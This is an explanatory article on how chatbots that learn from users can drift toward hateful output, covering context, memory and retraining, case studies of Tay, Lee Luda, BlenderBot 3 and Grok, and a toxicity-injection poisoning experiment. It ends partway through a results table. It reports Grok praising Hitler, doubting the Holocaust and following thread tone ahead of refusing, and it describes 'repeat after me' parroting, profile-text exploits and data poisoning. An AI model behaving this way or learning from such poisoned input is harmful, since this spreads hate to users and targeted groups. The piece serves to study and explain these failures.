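# How chatbots that learn from users drift toward hateful and conspiratorial output

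## How can what users say change what a chatbot says later?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Companies have reason to keep a chatbot learning after release, since users correct its mistakes, show what they like and mention things that happened after its training ended. But users also type abuse. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launching it in 2016, after people on Twitter got it to post racist messages, and several chatbots since then have produced hateful or conspiratorial text in public. These failures look alike to an observer but may have quite different causes within the systems, and those causes differ in how many people they affect and whether anyone can reverse them.

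### Context, memory and weights

A model writes its reply in tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The probabilities depend on numbers inside the model called weights. Training adjusts the weights over millions of sentences until sensible continuations become likely. Everyone who uses a given model uses the same weights.

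A short formula holds the whole process:

y ~ p(y | C, M; θ)

Here y is the reply, and "~" means that the software draws it at random from the probabilities on the right. C is the context that the model reads before it replies, made up of the company's standing instructions and the conversation so far. M is text from a store outside the conversation, such as notes about the user or posts found by a search. θ stands for the weights. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version with only the conversation history and the weights. The shorter version is enough to describe a single reply, because the model reads stored text as part of its context. The formula here lists M separately because the store remains after the conversation ends.

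Only C, M and θ determine the reply, apart from any filter a company places between the model and the reader. Someone who wants to change what a chatbot will say later therefore has to change at least one of the three.

### Following one message

Suppose that a user types "immigrants are vermin" into a chatbot. What happens next depends on where the sentence ends up.

| Where the message goes | What it changes | How long the change lasts | Whom it reaches | How to undo it |
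|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | C | Until the chat ends or grows too long for the model to read whole | That user | Start a new chat |
| Persistent memory | M | Until someone deletes the note | That user, or everyone who shares the store | Delete the note and the chat behind it |
| Posts that the chatbot can search | M | As long as the post stays public | Anyone whose question brings the post up | Delete or hide the post |
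| Retraining on conversations | θ | The life of that model, and longer if the company reuses the data | Every user | Go back to an older model, or retrain without the message |
| Training on ratings | θ | The same as for retraining | Every user | The same, leaving out the rating |

A user's sentence stays in the context, C, so every later reply in the conversation depends on it. The model may object to the sentence or pick up its tone. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that a model will often correct an answer after the user complains about it. These adjustments don't change the model's weights. Even telling a model that it did a good job has no effect on them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, and a stranger who opens the same chatbot a second later gets it unchanged. However, the sentence can remain in the context through a very long conversation. Google's older Gemini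 1.5 Pro could take in about two million tokens at once, or some 25 novels.

Persistent memory carries a user's remark into later chats, probably as a summary ("the user is hostile to immigration") rather than word for word. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected accounts such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's Claude now adds topics to its memory during a chat, and the user can read, edit or delete each entry, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. ChatGPT stores a saved memory separately from the chat it came from, so a user who deletes only the chat may leave the memory behind. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT mention the information less often but doesn't erase its source. Pausing Claude's memory also keeps the old entries, and Anthropic warns that only a reset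 deletes them for good.

These notes normally affect one person, but they can also be shared between users. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe a product of their own firm, The Memory Company, in which AI agents write short lessons into a store that other agents can read, including agents that serve other users and run on other models. The researchers tested it on 97 simulated bank-service tasks, with four attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 24.8 percent of attempts without the store and 39.7 percent when it could save rules drawn from corrections to its failures. Another model, Mistral Large, gained 22 percentage points from only reading the store that Claude had filled. Neither model's weights changed. The results show that a shared store of text can substantially change how a model performs, even if that model did not write any of it. They are not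 evidence that hateful notes spread in the same way, because the lessons were useful and the product screens out malicious entries.

With retrieval, a chatbot can use the sentence even if the person who wrote it has never spoken to the chatbot. If the user posts it on the social network X, Grok, the chatbot built into X, can find it. X explains in its guide to Grok that the chatbot can search public posts in real time while it prepares an answer. A stranger who asks about immigration may therefore get a reply that draws on the post. Grok's weights and instructions determine whether it repeats, disputes or ignores the claim. If the author makes the account private, Grok can no longer use the post for answers or training.

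Retraining puts the sentence into θ. In dialogue-based learning a company periodically retrains a released chatbot on its recent conversations, and whatever the model picks up there goes to everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that quite raw conversations will do as material. They took 14,000 real chats, which gave them about 50,000 exchanges, and scored every token of every reply by comparing two probabilities:

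log p(token | C, the user's next message; θ) − log p(token | C; θ)

The training reinforces tokens that the model rates as more likely after seeing the user's response, and penalises those it rates as less likely. For example, if a user demands a YES or NO on whether water is wet and complains when the model answers "YES, water is wet", the surplus words become less likely. After such training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions and did no worse on the other tests. But the same formula would apply if the user's next message were "immigrants are vermin", because it has no term to distinguish a fair complaint from an abusive one. Either the model has to make that distinction when it reads the message, or the company has to clean the data first.

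Ratings work differently because they apply to the chatbot's reply, not the user's sentence. Preference training makes highly rated replies more likely, so if the chatbot agrees about the vermin and the user clicks the thumbs-up, training on that click favours agreement. Ratings can also come from users' behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding-tool company Cursor, describes turning that behaviour into a score, based partly on whether the assistant's edit stays in the code and whether the user sends an annoyed follow-up.

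Harmful material is also hardest to remove once it is in a model's weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a harmful document can simply be deleted, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Users who change their minds about sharing their data face the same limit. If someone turns off training on their Claude chats, future training runs won't use them, but the data stays in models already trained and in runs already under way, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*.

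### When companies change the weights

Most large chatbots' weights do not change during conversations. The company trains a model, fixes its weights, tests it and releases it. Feedback then accumulates until the company trains and tests a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats this separation as the basis of current safety testing, since users get the same model that the testers examined. Tablan and colleagues list other obstacles to updating a model continually. Updates require training equipment, can make the model lose old abilities as it gains new ones, and need new safety checks each time. Transformer adds that if a model updated after each piece of feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist.

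*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "inference-time continual learning" for any system that saves information from use, in its weights or another store, so that earlier input affects later behaviour. A chatbot with persistent memory already meets this definition. Among the products described here, Cursor comes closest to doing this with weights, although it still trains its model in a separate step from use. It collects billions of tokens of user interaction, converts them into scores, adjusts all the weights of its Composer model, runs a set of tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours.

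For the general chatbots, the companies' data policies set out what may go into the next version:

- OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. It leaves out business and API customers (the API is the service through which programmers build on its models) unless they opt in.
- Google ties training to a setting called Keep activity. When a user turns it off, future chats do not train its models. Chats that human reviewers have already seen stay on file for up to three years even if the user deletes them, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as it stood in October 2026.
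- Anthropic has asked each consumer to choose since August 2025, when Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced the change. For those who agree it keeps the data for five years. Chats that its safety systems flag may train its safeguard models whatever the user chose.
- X may pass public posts, as well as conversations with Grok, to Grok's developer xAI for training, and offers an opt-out.

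Rating a reply with the thumbs buttons can let a company train on a conversation even if the user has opted out of training. If a ChatGPT user rates a reply after opting out, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. With Google, feedback from someone who has turned Keep activity off includes the last 24 hours of chats. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* X also makes an exception to its opt-out for feedback on Grok.

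A policy like this permits training on conversations but reveals little about what the company actually does. OpenAI does state that ChatGPT improves through further training on conversations, but Kleine Buening and colleagues write that what users reveal in their chats typically goes unused. Both may be right if companies train on only a small, heavily filtered share of conversations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a timetable for training in these policies. X writes in its guide that where Grok powers other features, such as recommendations, opting out does not stop a deployed model "from learning as a result of its normal use". X does not explain whether this means changing the model's weights or only storing data about the user.

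### What counts as harmful, and what counts as drift

Four labels are common in research on chatbots that go wrong. Toxic text is insulting, threatening or crude enough to drive people out of a conversation. Hateful text attacks or degrades people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnicity. Extremist text promotes a cause that justifies violence or taking away other people's basic rights. Conspiratorial text blames events on a secret plot by powerful people and sticks to that explanation despite the evidence. The labels overlap, but a text can fit one without fitting another. For example, "You idiot" is toxic but not hateful, while an essay in favour of expelling a minority is hateful even if it is polite.

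The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes* reports an experiment by Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman. They had GPT-4 Turbo, in the role of a novelist, list 252 names of Jewish and non-Jewish Americans and write a 100-word biography for each. They then removed the religious markers and had AI systems rate the characters. The systems rated characters with Jewish names as more competent, dominant and obsessive, and as less warm and likable. DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral produced the same pattern.

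One such biography might describe a brilliant, driven lawyer named Ethan Katz who has few close friends. A moderator who reads only this one will find no insult and no claim about Jews, and would be right to say that novels are full of such lawyers. A reader who has seen all 252 will recognise an old stereotype. A percentage of "toxic replies" will therefore depend on whether the researchers judge each text separately or look for a tendency across all of them. OpenAI filters hate speech out of the web text that it trains on, but a filter of that sort would not catch a sentence that calls a lawyer brilliant and cold.

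Gilead and Gutman also got their result without a hostile user. The stereotype was already present when their tests began, and it most likely came from the original training data. Drift is a change over time in what a chatbot tends to say, caused by text it has taken in since release, so their result shows prejudice but not drift. To establish drift, a tester has to ask the chatbot the same questions at two dates, many times on each, because a single reply is partly chance. Testing from a new account with an empty memory helps to separate a change in θ from a change in M. The tester must also rule out changes made by the company, since an engineer can alter a chatbot's behavior overnight by rewriting its standing instructions.

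A chatbot can drift even when nobody is attacking it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from whatever satisfies its users. People who object to a refusal usually turn out to have an honest purpose, so the assistant gradually refuses everyone less often. The example is hypothetical, but each step in it is ordinary.

Parroting is easy to mistake for drift. If a user types "repeat after me: immigrants are vermin" and the chatbot complies, a screenshot can make it look as if the chatbot holds that view. The next user still gets the usual answer, because neither M nor θ has changed. Parroting can lead to drift later, though. If the chatbot replied in public, a search may bring the reply back as M, and if the company retrains on that conversation, the reply becomes training data that can change θ.

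## What went wrong with Tay, Lee Luda, BlenderBot 3 and Grok?

In the popular account of Tay, trolls sent Microsoft's chatbot racist messages, it learned from them, and in less than a day it was producing racist messages itself. The trolls' messages and Tay's racist output are well documented, but the learning is only partly established because Microsoft published very little about how Tay worked. The same account doesn't fit three later scandals. Lee Luda got its language from private messages that people had written before its release. Meta had not yet retrained BlenderBot 3 on the public's conversations when the chatbot's replies began to embarrass the company. xAI traced Grok's praise of Hitler to a few lines of instructions.

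### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The bot had the persona of a young American woman, and Microsoft wanted it to entertain people aged 18 to 24 and help the company's researchers study how software can hold a conversation.

Twitter users soon discovered that they could get Tay to post a slur under its own name by writing "repeat after me" followed by the slur. Many of Tay's worst tweets came about this way, which required no learning from earlier users.

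Other tweets are harder to explain because nobody dictated them. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it "was made up". Another user asked if the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay began by parroting its users and ended up generating racially charged posts of its own.

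Microsoft took Tay offline within a day. By then it had posted about 96,000 tweets in some 16 hours, or roughly 100 a minute, too many for Microsoft's staff to read before they went out. On the Thursday a spokesperson told eWeek that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The next day Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the one the attackers used, and he promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. He did not explain the weakness, and Microsoft has never made clear whether "repeat after me" was a feature its engineers built or a habit Tay had picked up.

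*TayTweets with Trolls* (2017), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, gives the popular explanation for Tay's Holocaust denial, which is that Tay used people's responses to refine its conversational model. Microsoft encouraged this explanation by promising on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016). But the same sentence also promised an experience "more personalized for you", which sounds more like keeping notes about each user than retraining a model that everybody shares.

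At least four things could have produced the Holocaust reply:

- Tay's original data may have contained Holocaust denial. Microsoft had built the bot partly from public data, and its filters may have missed some.
- The user's earlier messages may have set the tone. That would be a change in the context, C, and it would have ended with the conversation.
- Tay may have stored phrases from some users and reused them with others, which would be a change in M.
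- Microsoft's software may have adjusted the model itself during the day, which would be a change in θ.

Tay's behavior would count as drift only if the bot had stored phrases or its model had been adjusted, and either could fit the surviving tweets. The tweets seemed to get worse as the day went on, which could be a sign of learning, but word of the game was also spreading. If ten times as many people are trying to get a slur out of a bot in its twelfth hour as in its first, it will produce more slurs even if it has not changed.

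Tay also contradicted itself, calling feminism a cancer but also posting "i love feminism now". This is weak evidence that it was adapting its replies to whoever was talking to it, since steady retraining by people who hate feminists should have pushed its opinions in one direction. The evidence is weak because a badly trained bot may contradict itself too. Comparing Tay's answers to similar harmless questions early and late in the day would give better evidence, but Microsoft never published the logs. Later experiments with other chatbots make corruption through retraining plausible, but they don't show whether it happened to Tay.

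Microsoft had reason to expect better from Tay because its earlier chatbot, XiaoIce, had some 40 million users in China. Lee presented Tay as a test of whether the idea would work in a very different culture. Motherboard noted that XiaoIce never met the kind of abuse that Tay did, and wondered how Microsoft could have missed that Twitter is a hub for abusive language. The contrast suggests that the people around a chatbot strongly influence what it posts, but it doesn't show how Tay took up their words. The two bots also worked in different languages and on different platforms, and XiaoIce might have done just as badly if thousands of people had set out to break it.

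### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup, released Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020. The chatbot had the persona of a 20-year-old college student and attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. By early January, users were complaining about vulgar replies that were racist, homophobic or contemptuous of disabled people. Scatter Lab withdrew Luda that month, about three weeks after its release.

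Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from a privacy case. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission began investigating in mid-January and announced its decision on 28 April 2021. Scatter Lab had built Luda from conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk, which people had given to two of its older apps, Textat and Science of Love, typically to learn what a partner or a crush felt about them. *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data* (Lee, 2021) reported that the commission counted 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people, or nearly 16,000 per person. Scatter Lab had no valid consent to use these messages for a chatbot.

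The commission found that Scatter Lab used the messages both to develop Luda and to run it between February 2020 and January 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* (2021). The second use was more unusual, because Luda picked each reply from a store of about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written on KakaoTalk, rather than composing it word by word. In terms of the formula, Scatter Lab had put people's private chats into θ, through training, and into M.

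A hateful reply from Luda was therefore quite likely a sentence that a real woman had once sent to a friend or boyfriend. She may have meant it hatefully, or she may have written "ugh, so creepy" about a horror film and the software reused it to answer a question about lesbians.

The commission found eight violations of the country's privacy law and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, about $92,900. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) breaks this down into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million. Verdict reported that the messages included data on 200,000 children under 14, and that names and other personal details ended up on the code-sharing site GitHub. The penalty was for these privacy violations, so the commission didn't need to determine what caused each offensive reply.

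Nothing in these findings indicates that Luda changed because of what its 750,000 users typed. Some of them surely baited it with leading questions, which affected the sentences it picked, but it picked them from an existing set of 100 million. This makes Luda a poor example of drift. It also means that banning every troll on the first day might not have prevented the scandal, because Luda would still have had the same sentences to choose from.

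### BlenderBot 3

Meta intended BlenderBot 3 to learn from the public. On 5 August 2022, it opened a demonstration of the chatbot to adults in the United States. BlenderBot 3 was built on Meta's language model OPT-175B, and it could search the internet and keep long-term notes about its user and its own persona. People could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and explain what was wrong with it. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a plan to use this feedback to improve the model, release it again and look for further mistakes.

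By Monday, 8 August, days after BlenderBot 3's release, Fortune (2022) was reporting that the bot had made antisemitic remarks and given confused answers about whether Joe Biden was president. It told some people that Donald Trump still was, according to Information Age (2022). Joelle Pineau, who directed Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies "painful" to see but defended the public test as necessary.

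At launch, Meta said that 0.16 percent of BlenderBot 3's replies had been flagged as rude or inappropriate. A few days later, Pineau reported that users had flagged 0.11 percent of 260,000 messages (about 286) as inappropriate, 1.36 percent as nonsensical and 1 percent as off-topic.

These percentages are low, but a few hundred bad replies are enough for a news story, and it's hard to know what the percentages measure. Only a quarter of the participants gave feedback. Everyone who used the demo had agreed not to provoke the bot on purpose, but someone who did so to get an antisemitic reply might well have taken a screenshot instead of pressing thumbs-down. The "inappropriate" category also covers crude jokes as well as hateful replies, and it may leave out a polite conspiracy theory that the user agreed with.

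The timing strongly suggests that users had not corrupted the model. In the same update, Pineau wrote that Meta had collected 70,000 conversations, "which we will use to improve BlenderBot 3", so Meta had not yet retrained the model on them. Xu, Ju and colleagues later used the demo's conversations and feedback to train a separate model, BlenderBot 3x, which they described in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023).

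BlenderBot 3's bad replies more likely came from sources that were present on the first day. In Meta's safety tests before launch, the raw model scored about the same as BlenderBot 2, and Meta acknowledged that all chatbots sometimes produce biased or offensive text. A question alone could bring out a prejudice learned from the original training data. Search may also have been a source, especially of the mistake about the president, since many web pages from before January 2021 call Trump the president. The training data could have produced that error as well. The demo could display the search results or stored notes behind a message, which gave users a way to tell these sources apart, but a screenshot of the reply alone doesn't show which one was responsible.

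### Grok before July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots that Musk considered left-leaning. On X, anyone can tag @grok under a post and ask whether it is true, and Grok answers in public. A mistake by Grok therefore tends to have an audience from the start, and its replies stay in the thread for the next person, and for Grok, to read.

PolitiFact describes several blunders by Grok in 2025. In February, X users found that an xAI engineer had instructed Grok to suppress posts accusing Musk of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. It also expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, on the grounds that numbers can serve political narratives. xAI attributed both May incidents to an employee's unauthorised change, and promised to prevent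 such changes and publish Grok's standing instructions.

If xAI's explanation is right, one employee did in an afternoon what the trolls who attacked Tay had to attempt thousands of times. A chatbot's standing instructions are in the context of every conversation, whereas a user's message is in the context of only one.

### The sixteen hours in July

In early July 2025 Musk announced an update that would "significantly" improve Grok. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed the software that prepares posts for Grok to answer. The next day Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the replies that morning and froze the public account 16 hours after the change, though people could still talk to Grok in a private tab.

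Poland reported Grok to the European Commission for insulting Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, according to Maginative (2025).

Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. Late on 11 July, xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" in a series of posts, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. xAI said the update had brought back old instructions that left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", even extremist ones, and that the underlying language model was not the cause.

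To find the cause, xAI ran what engineers call ablations, which means taking out one part at a time and seeing whether the fault goes away. It ended up with three instructions:

- Grok was to tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok was to work out the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- Grok was to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post had already covered.

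None of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. xAI says they acted in combination with the posts Grok was reading. Suppose someone writes a post blaming Jews for a flood, two friends agree, and a fourth person tags Grok to ask what it thinks. Grok has been instructed to match the tone of the thread, which is antisemitic, and to be engaging, which favours a lively answer over a refusal. Its reply then becomes part of the thread, so the next time someone tags Grok, it has an even more antisemitic thread to match. xAI wrote that the instructions caused Grok to reinforce leanings that users had already triggered, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that xAI also admitted Grok put following the earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing.

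This mechanism is believable, and it places the fault in C and M, with the weights unchanged. But the evidence for it comes almost entirely from xAI, which named the three instructions but gave no numbers from the ablations, such as how often Grok produced hateful replies with each line removed. The end of the episode also reveals little about the cause, because Grok's public replies stopped when xAI froze the account. It would have helped to compare the private tab, where the update to the public bot did not apply. If the new instructions were the whole cause, the same questions should have got ordinary answers there.

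Engadget noted that some of Grok's replies with Nazi references came without any prompting. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations "easily falsified", according to a TechCrunch report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Johnston pointed to a widely shared exchange in which Grok made antisemitic remarks with no bigoted post earlier in the thread, and continued while several users argued back.

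That exchange is a serious problem for Musk's explanation, because a bot that was too compliant should have stopped when people told it to. It is less of a problem for xAI's longer explanation, because the instruction to offend the politically correct does not depend on anyone else in the thread being a bigot. But xAI's explanation centred on "existing X user posts", and this thread had no hateful posts for Grok to copy. The hatred must have come from somewhere else, most likely from the model's training.

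The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the apology a flimsy excuse. It attributes the trouble to Musk's wish to build his own politics into Grok and treats the old instructions as one symptom of that. The Decoder points out that in the revised instructions, xAI still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it had solid evidence for them. xAI also told it to assume that the media and X users are biased. Grok 4, which xAI released that week, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects like immigration and abortion. xAI said it would correct this in the model.

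There are other hints that the instructions were not the only cause. On 13 July, Musk complained on X that the internet has a vast amount of left-wing writing, much less right-wing writing and not much in the middle, which is a complaint about the material that models learn from. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has since sued the company, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports Kim's claim that after the Hitler episode he worked on reassessing Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, someone at xAI thought that the model itself needed checking.

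The instructions probably set off the July episode, and the weights probably allowed it. A model with a firm disposition to refuse would not call itself MechaHitler because someone had asked it to be engaging. But this is an inference, since xAI has not described the model's training in any detail. Grok did drift in the sense that it changed over time, but the change happened overnight and came from xAI's instructions. Users' posts since release mattered because the instructions told Grok to imitate them.

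Once Grok's account was back, it told users that xAI had fixed a bug which had made it an "unwitting echo for extremist posts". This shouldn't count as evidence for xAI's explanation, because a chatbot has no memory of its own faults and Grok had access to the company's apology on X.

### Grok since then

Grok still produced hateful posts after the three instructions were removed, which suggests that those lines were not the only problem. In November 2025 it produced posts in French that questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. In March 2026, X users started asking it for "vulgar" comments with nothing held back. It answered with profanities about Islam and Hinduism, according to a Sky News analysis reported by Harris (2026) in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*. Other users got it to mock the victims of the Hillsborough stadium disaster and of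 the 1958 Munich air crash, which killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players.

The UK government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". Many disappeared, but LBC reported that nobody had announced any change to how Grok handles requests to be vulgar. When users objected to the Hillsborough post, Grok replied that the post was not hate speech under UK law because football fans are not a protected group.

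The route in March is fairly plain. People asked Grok for abuse and it supplied it, which requires only the user's message in C and a model that complies. The users left the wording to Grok, so this isn't quite parroting, but there is no sign that their requests changed the model. Musk's phrase "too compliant" fits these posts much better than it fits those of July 2025. In August 2026 users found another way to get Grok to post offensive messages, by exploiting the text in X profiles, according to IBTimes UK (2026). A profile is easy to overlook as a risk because it doesn't look like a message to a chatbot.

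Several authorities are now pursuing X or xAI over Grok, although hateful text is only a small part of most cases. France has gone furthest in pursuing the hateful text. Holocaust denial is a crime there, and in November 2025 Paris prosecutors added Grok's Auschwitz posts to an existing investigation of X's algorithm. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026. X called the allegations baseless, and Musk called the search a "political attack". He did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May the prosecutor asked investigating judges to take over the case. The suspected offences include contesting crimes against humanity with Grok's help (Hendrix, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, 2026). The prosecutor wants the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which is a step before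 any trial (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

The European Commission asked X about Grok's antisemitic posts on 19 September 2025, PPC Land reported, but it opened its formal investigation on 26 January 2026 for a different reason. At the turn of the year, X users had used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, and the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives such images as its main example of illegal content. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. X has to report on such risks every year, but none of its three reports has assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle also cites internal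 documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. The Commission had still not decided the case in early December 2026.

The Commission has already fined X 120 million euros under the same law, but over matters such as its blue checkmarks, Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, also over the sexualised images, Rankin (2026) reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. The company replied that it had promptly tightened its protections against misuse.

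A court may eventually get xAI to disclose more about how Grok works. For now, the public evidence on each case divides as follows.

| Case | Most likely route | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | C for the parroted tweets, unknown for the rest | Users dictated many tweets; Tay also produced offensive ones that nobody had dictated | That users' messages changed the model or a store shared between users |
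| Lee Luda, December 2020 to January 2021 | θ and M, filled before release | Scatter Lab used 9.4 billion private messages to build and run it | That particular hateful replies came from those messages |
| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | θ from the original training, perhaps M through web search | Offensive replies appeared before Meta had retrained on the demo's conversations | Whether training data or a search result lay behind a given reply |
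| Grok, May 2025 | C, through the standing instructions | Grok raised "white genocide" in unrelated replies; xAI blamed an unauthorised change | That the change explains every such reply, including the doubts about the Holocaust |
| Grok, July 2025 | C and M, through instructions to match users' posts | xAI named three instructions; some hateful replies came unprompted | That the model's training also contributed |
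| Grok, November 2025 | Unknown | Grok questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz | Any particular cause |
| Grok, March 2026 | C, through users' requests | Users asked for "vulgar" comments and got racist ones | That the model had not changed and was simply willing |
| Grok, August 2026 | C or M, through X profiles | Users exploited profile text to get offensive posts | That the effect lasted only as long as Grok was reading the text |

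## How much hostile conversation does it take to corrupt a retrained chatbot?

Microsoft never showed whether Tay learned from its trolls, but researchers can test whether a chatbot does. They let hostile users talk to it, retrain it on the conversations and count how often it is toxic to the next person. A team at Virginia Tech did this in 2023 with two small chatbots. How often the retrained chatbots were toxic depended heavily on what the next person typed. An amount of hostility that barely affected polite conversations was enough to make both chatbots start replying abusively to abusive messages.

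### How a chatbot learns from its own conversations

For dialogue-based learning, the Virginia Tech team followed a design by Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, who called their system a self-feeding chatbot. One cycle goes like this:

1. The company collects threads, which are whole conversations between the chatbot and its users.
2. Software cuts each thread into pairs. A pair consists of one reply and its context, usually the last few turns before it.
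3. The software keeps only the pairs in which a human wrote the reply.
4. The company fine-tunes the chatbot on these pairs, which means that it continues training the existing model on a small set of new text.
5. The company releases the updated chatbot, and its new conversations supply the next cycle.

A chatbot can learn from the user's half of a conversation because in small talk both speakers play the same role. If the chatbot asks about the weekend and the user answers "I went hiking with my sister", the chatbot can learn how people answer such a question. The chatbot's own replies are worse training material because they contain its mistakes. When Hancock and colleagues added them to a small training set, the chatbot's accuracy at picking the right reply out of 20 fell from 30.3 to 19.3 percent.

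For a chatbot that writes its replies token by token, fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to make this sum as large as possible over all the pairs:

Σ log p(rₜ | c, r₁ … rₜ₋₁; θ)

Here c is the context and rₜ is the token at position t in the human's reply. The formula has no term for whether the reply was friendly. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05. Their product is 0.01, and the sum of their logarithms is about −4.6. If training raises the last probability to 0.2, the sum rises to about −3.2, and the model becomes four times as likely to produce that reply in that context.

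Hancock and colleagues' system had a second component that estimated from the user's messages how satisfied the user was, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.5, the system added the user's reply to its training data. If it was below, the chatbot apologised, asked what it should have said, and learned from the answer. Training on 60,000 of these replies and 60,000 of these answers raised accuracy from 30.3 to 39.7 percent for a chatbot that had started with 20,000 examples of human conversation, and from 44.7 to 46.3 percent for one that had started with 131,000.

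This check would probably keep out a user who is furious with the chatbot, but it would let through a user happily telling it ethnic jokes. Nobody inspected the answers to "what should I have said?" before they went into the training data. That did little harm in 2019 because the users were paid workers who had been told to chat naturally. On a public website, trolls could answer the same question with whatever they wanted the chatbot to say.

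### Weeks and colleagues' experiment

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) tested two chatbots, both tiny by current standards, in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*. They built one, DD-BART, from a language model with 140 million weights and about 13,000 everyday dialogues from websites for learners of English. The other was a 400-million-weight version of BlenderBot, a predecessor of BlenderBot 3, which embarrassed Meta in 2022.

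Other chatbots played the ordinary users and automated agents played the hostile ones, so no humans took part. For each chatbot, the researchers generated 24,000 ten-turn threads. Five turns in each thread came from the user's side, which made 120,000 pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned the chatbot five times, each time on a random 60,000 of these pairs. They left out the satisfaction check because the chatbots still conversed well without it.

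They varied the injection rate, the share of threads in which the attacker planted at least one toxic message, from 1 to 40 percent. After retraining, each chatbot answered 1,000 ordinary messages from small talk between strangers and 1,000 toxic messages from Reddit. The response toxicity rate is the percentage of these messages that received a toxic reply.

The researchers tried three versions of the attack, each with different hostile text. The table gives the response toxicity rates for the version that did the most damage to ordinary conversation at high injection rates.

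| Injection rate | DD-BART, ordinary messages | DD-BART, toxic messages | BlenderBot, ordinary messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
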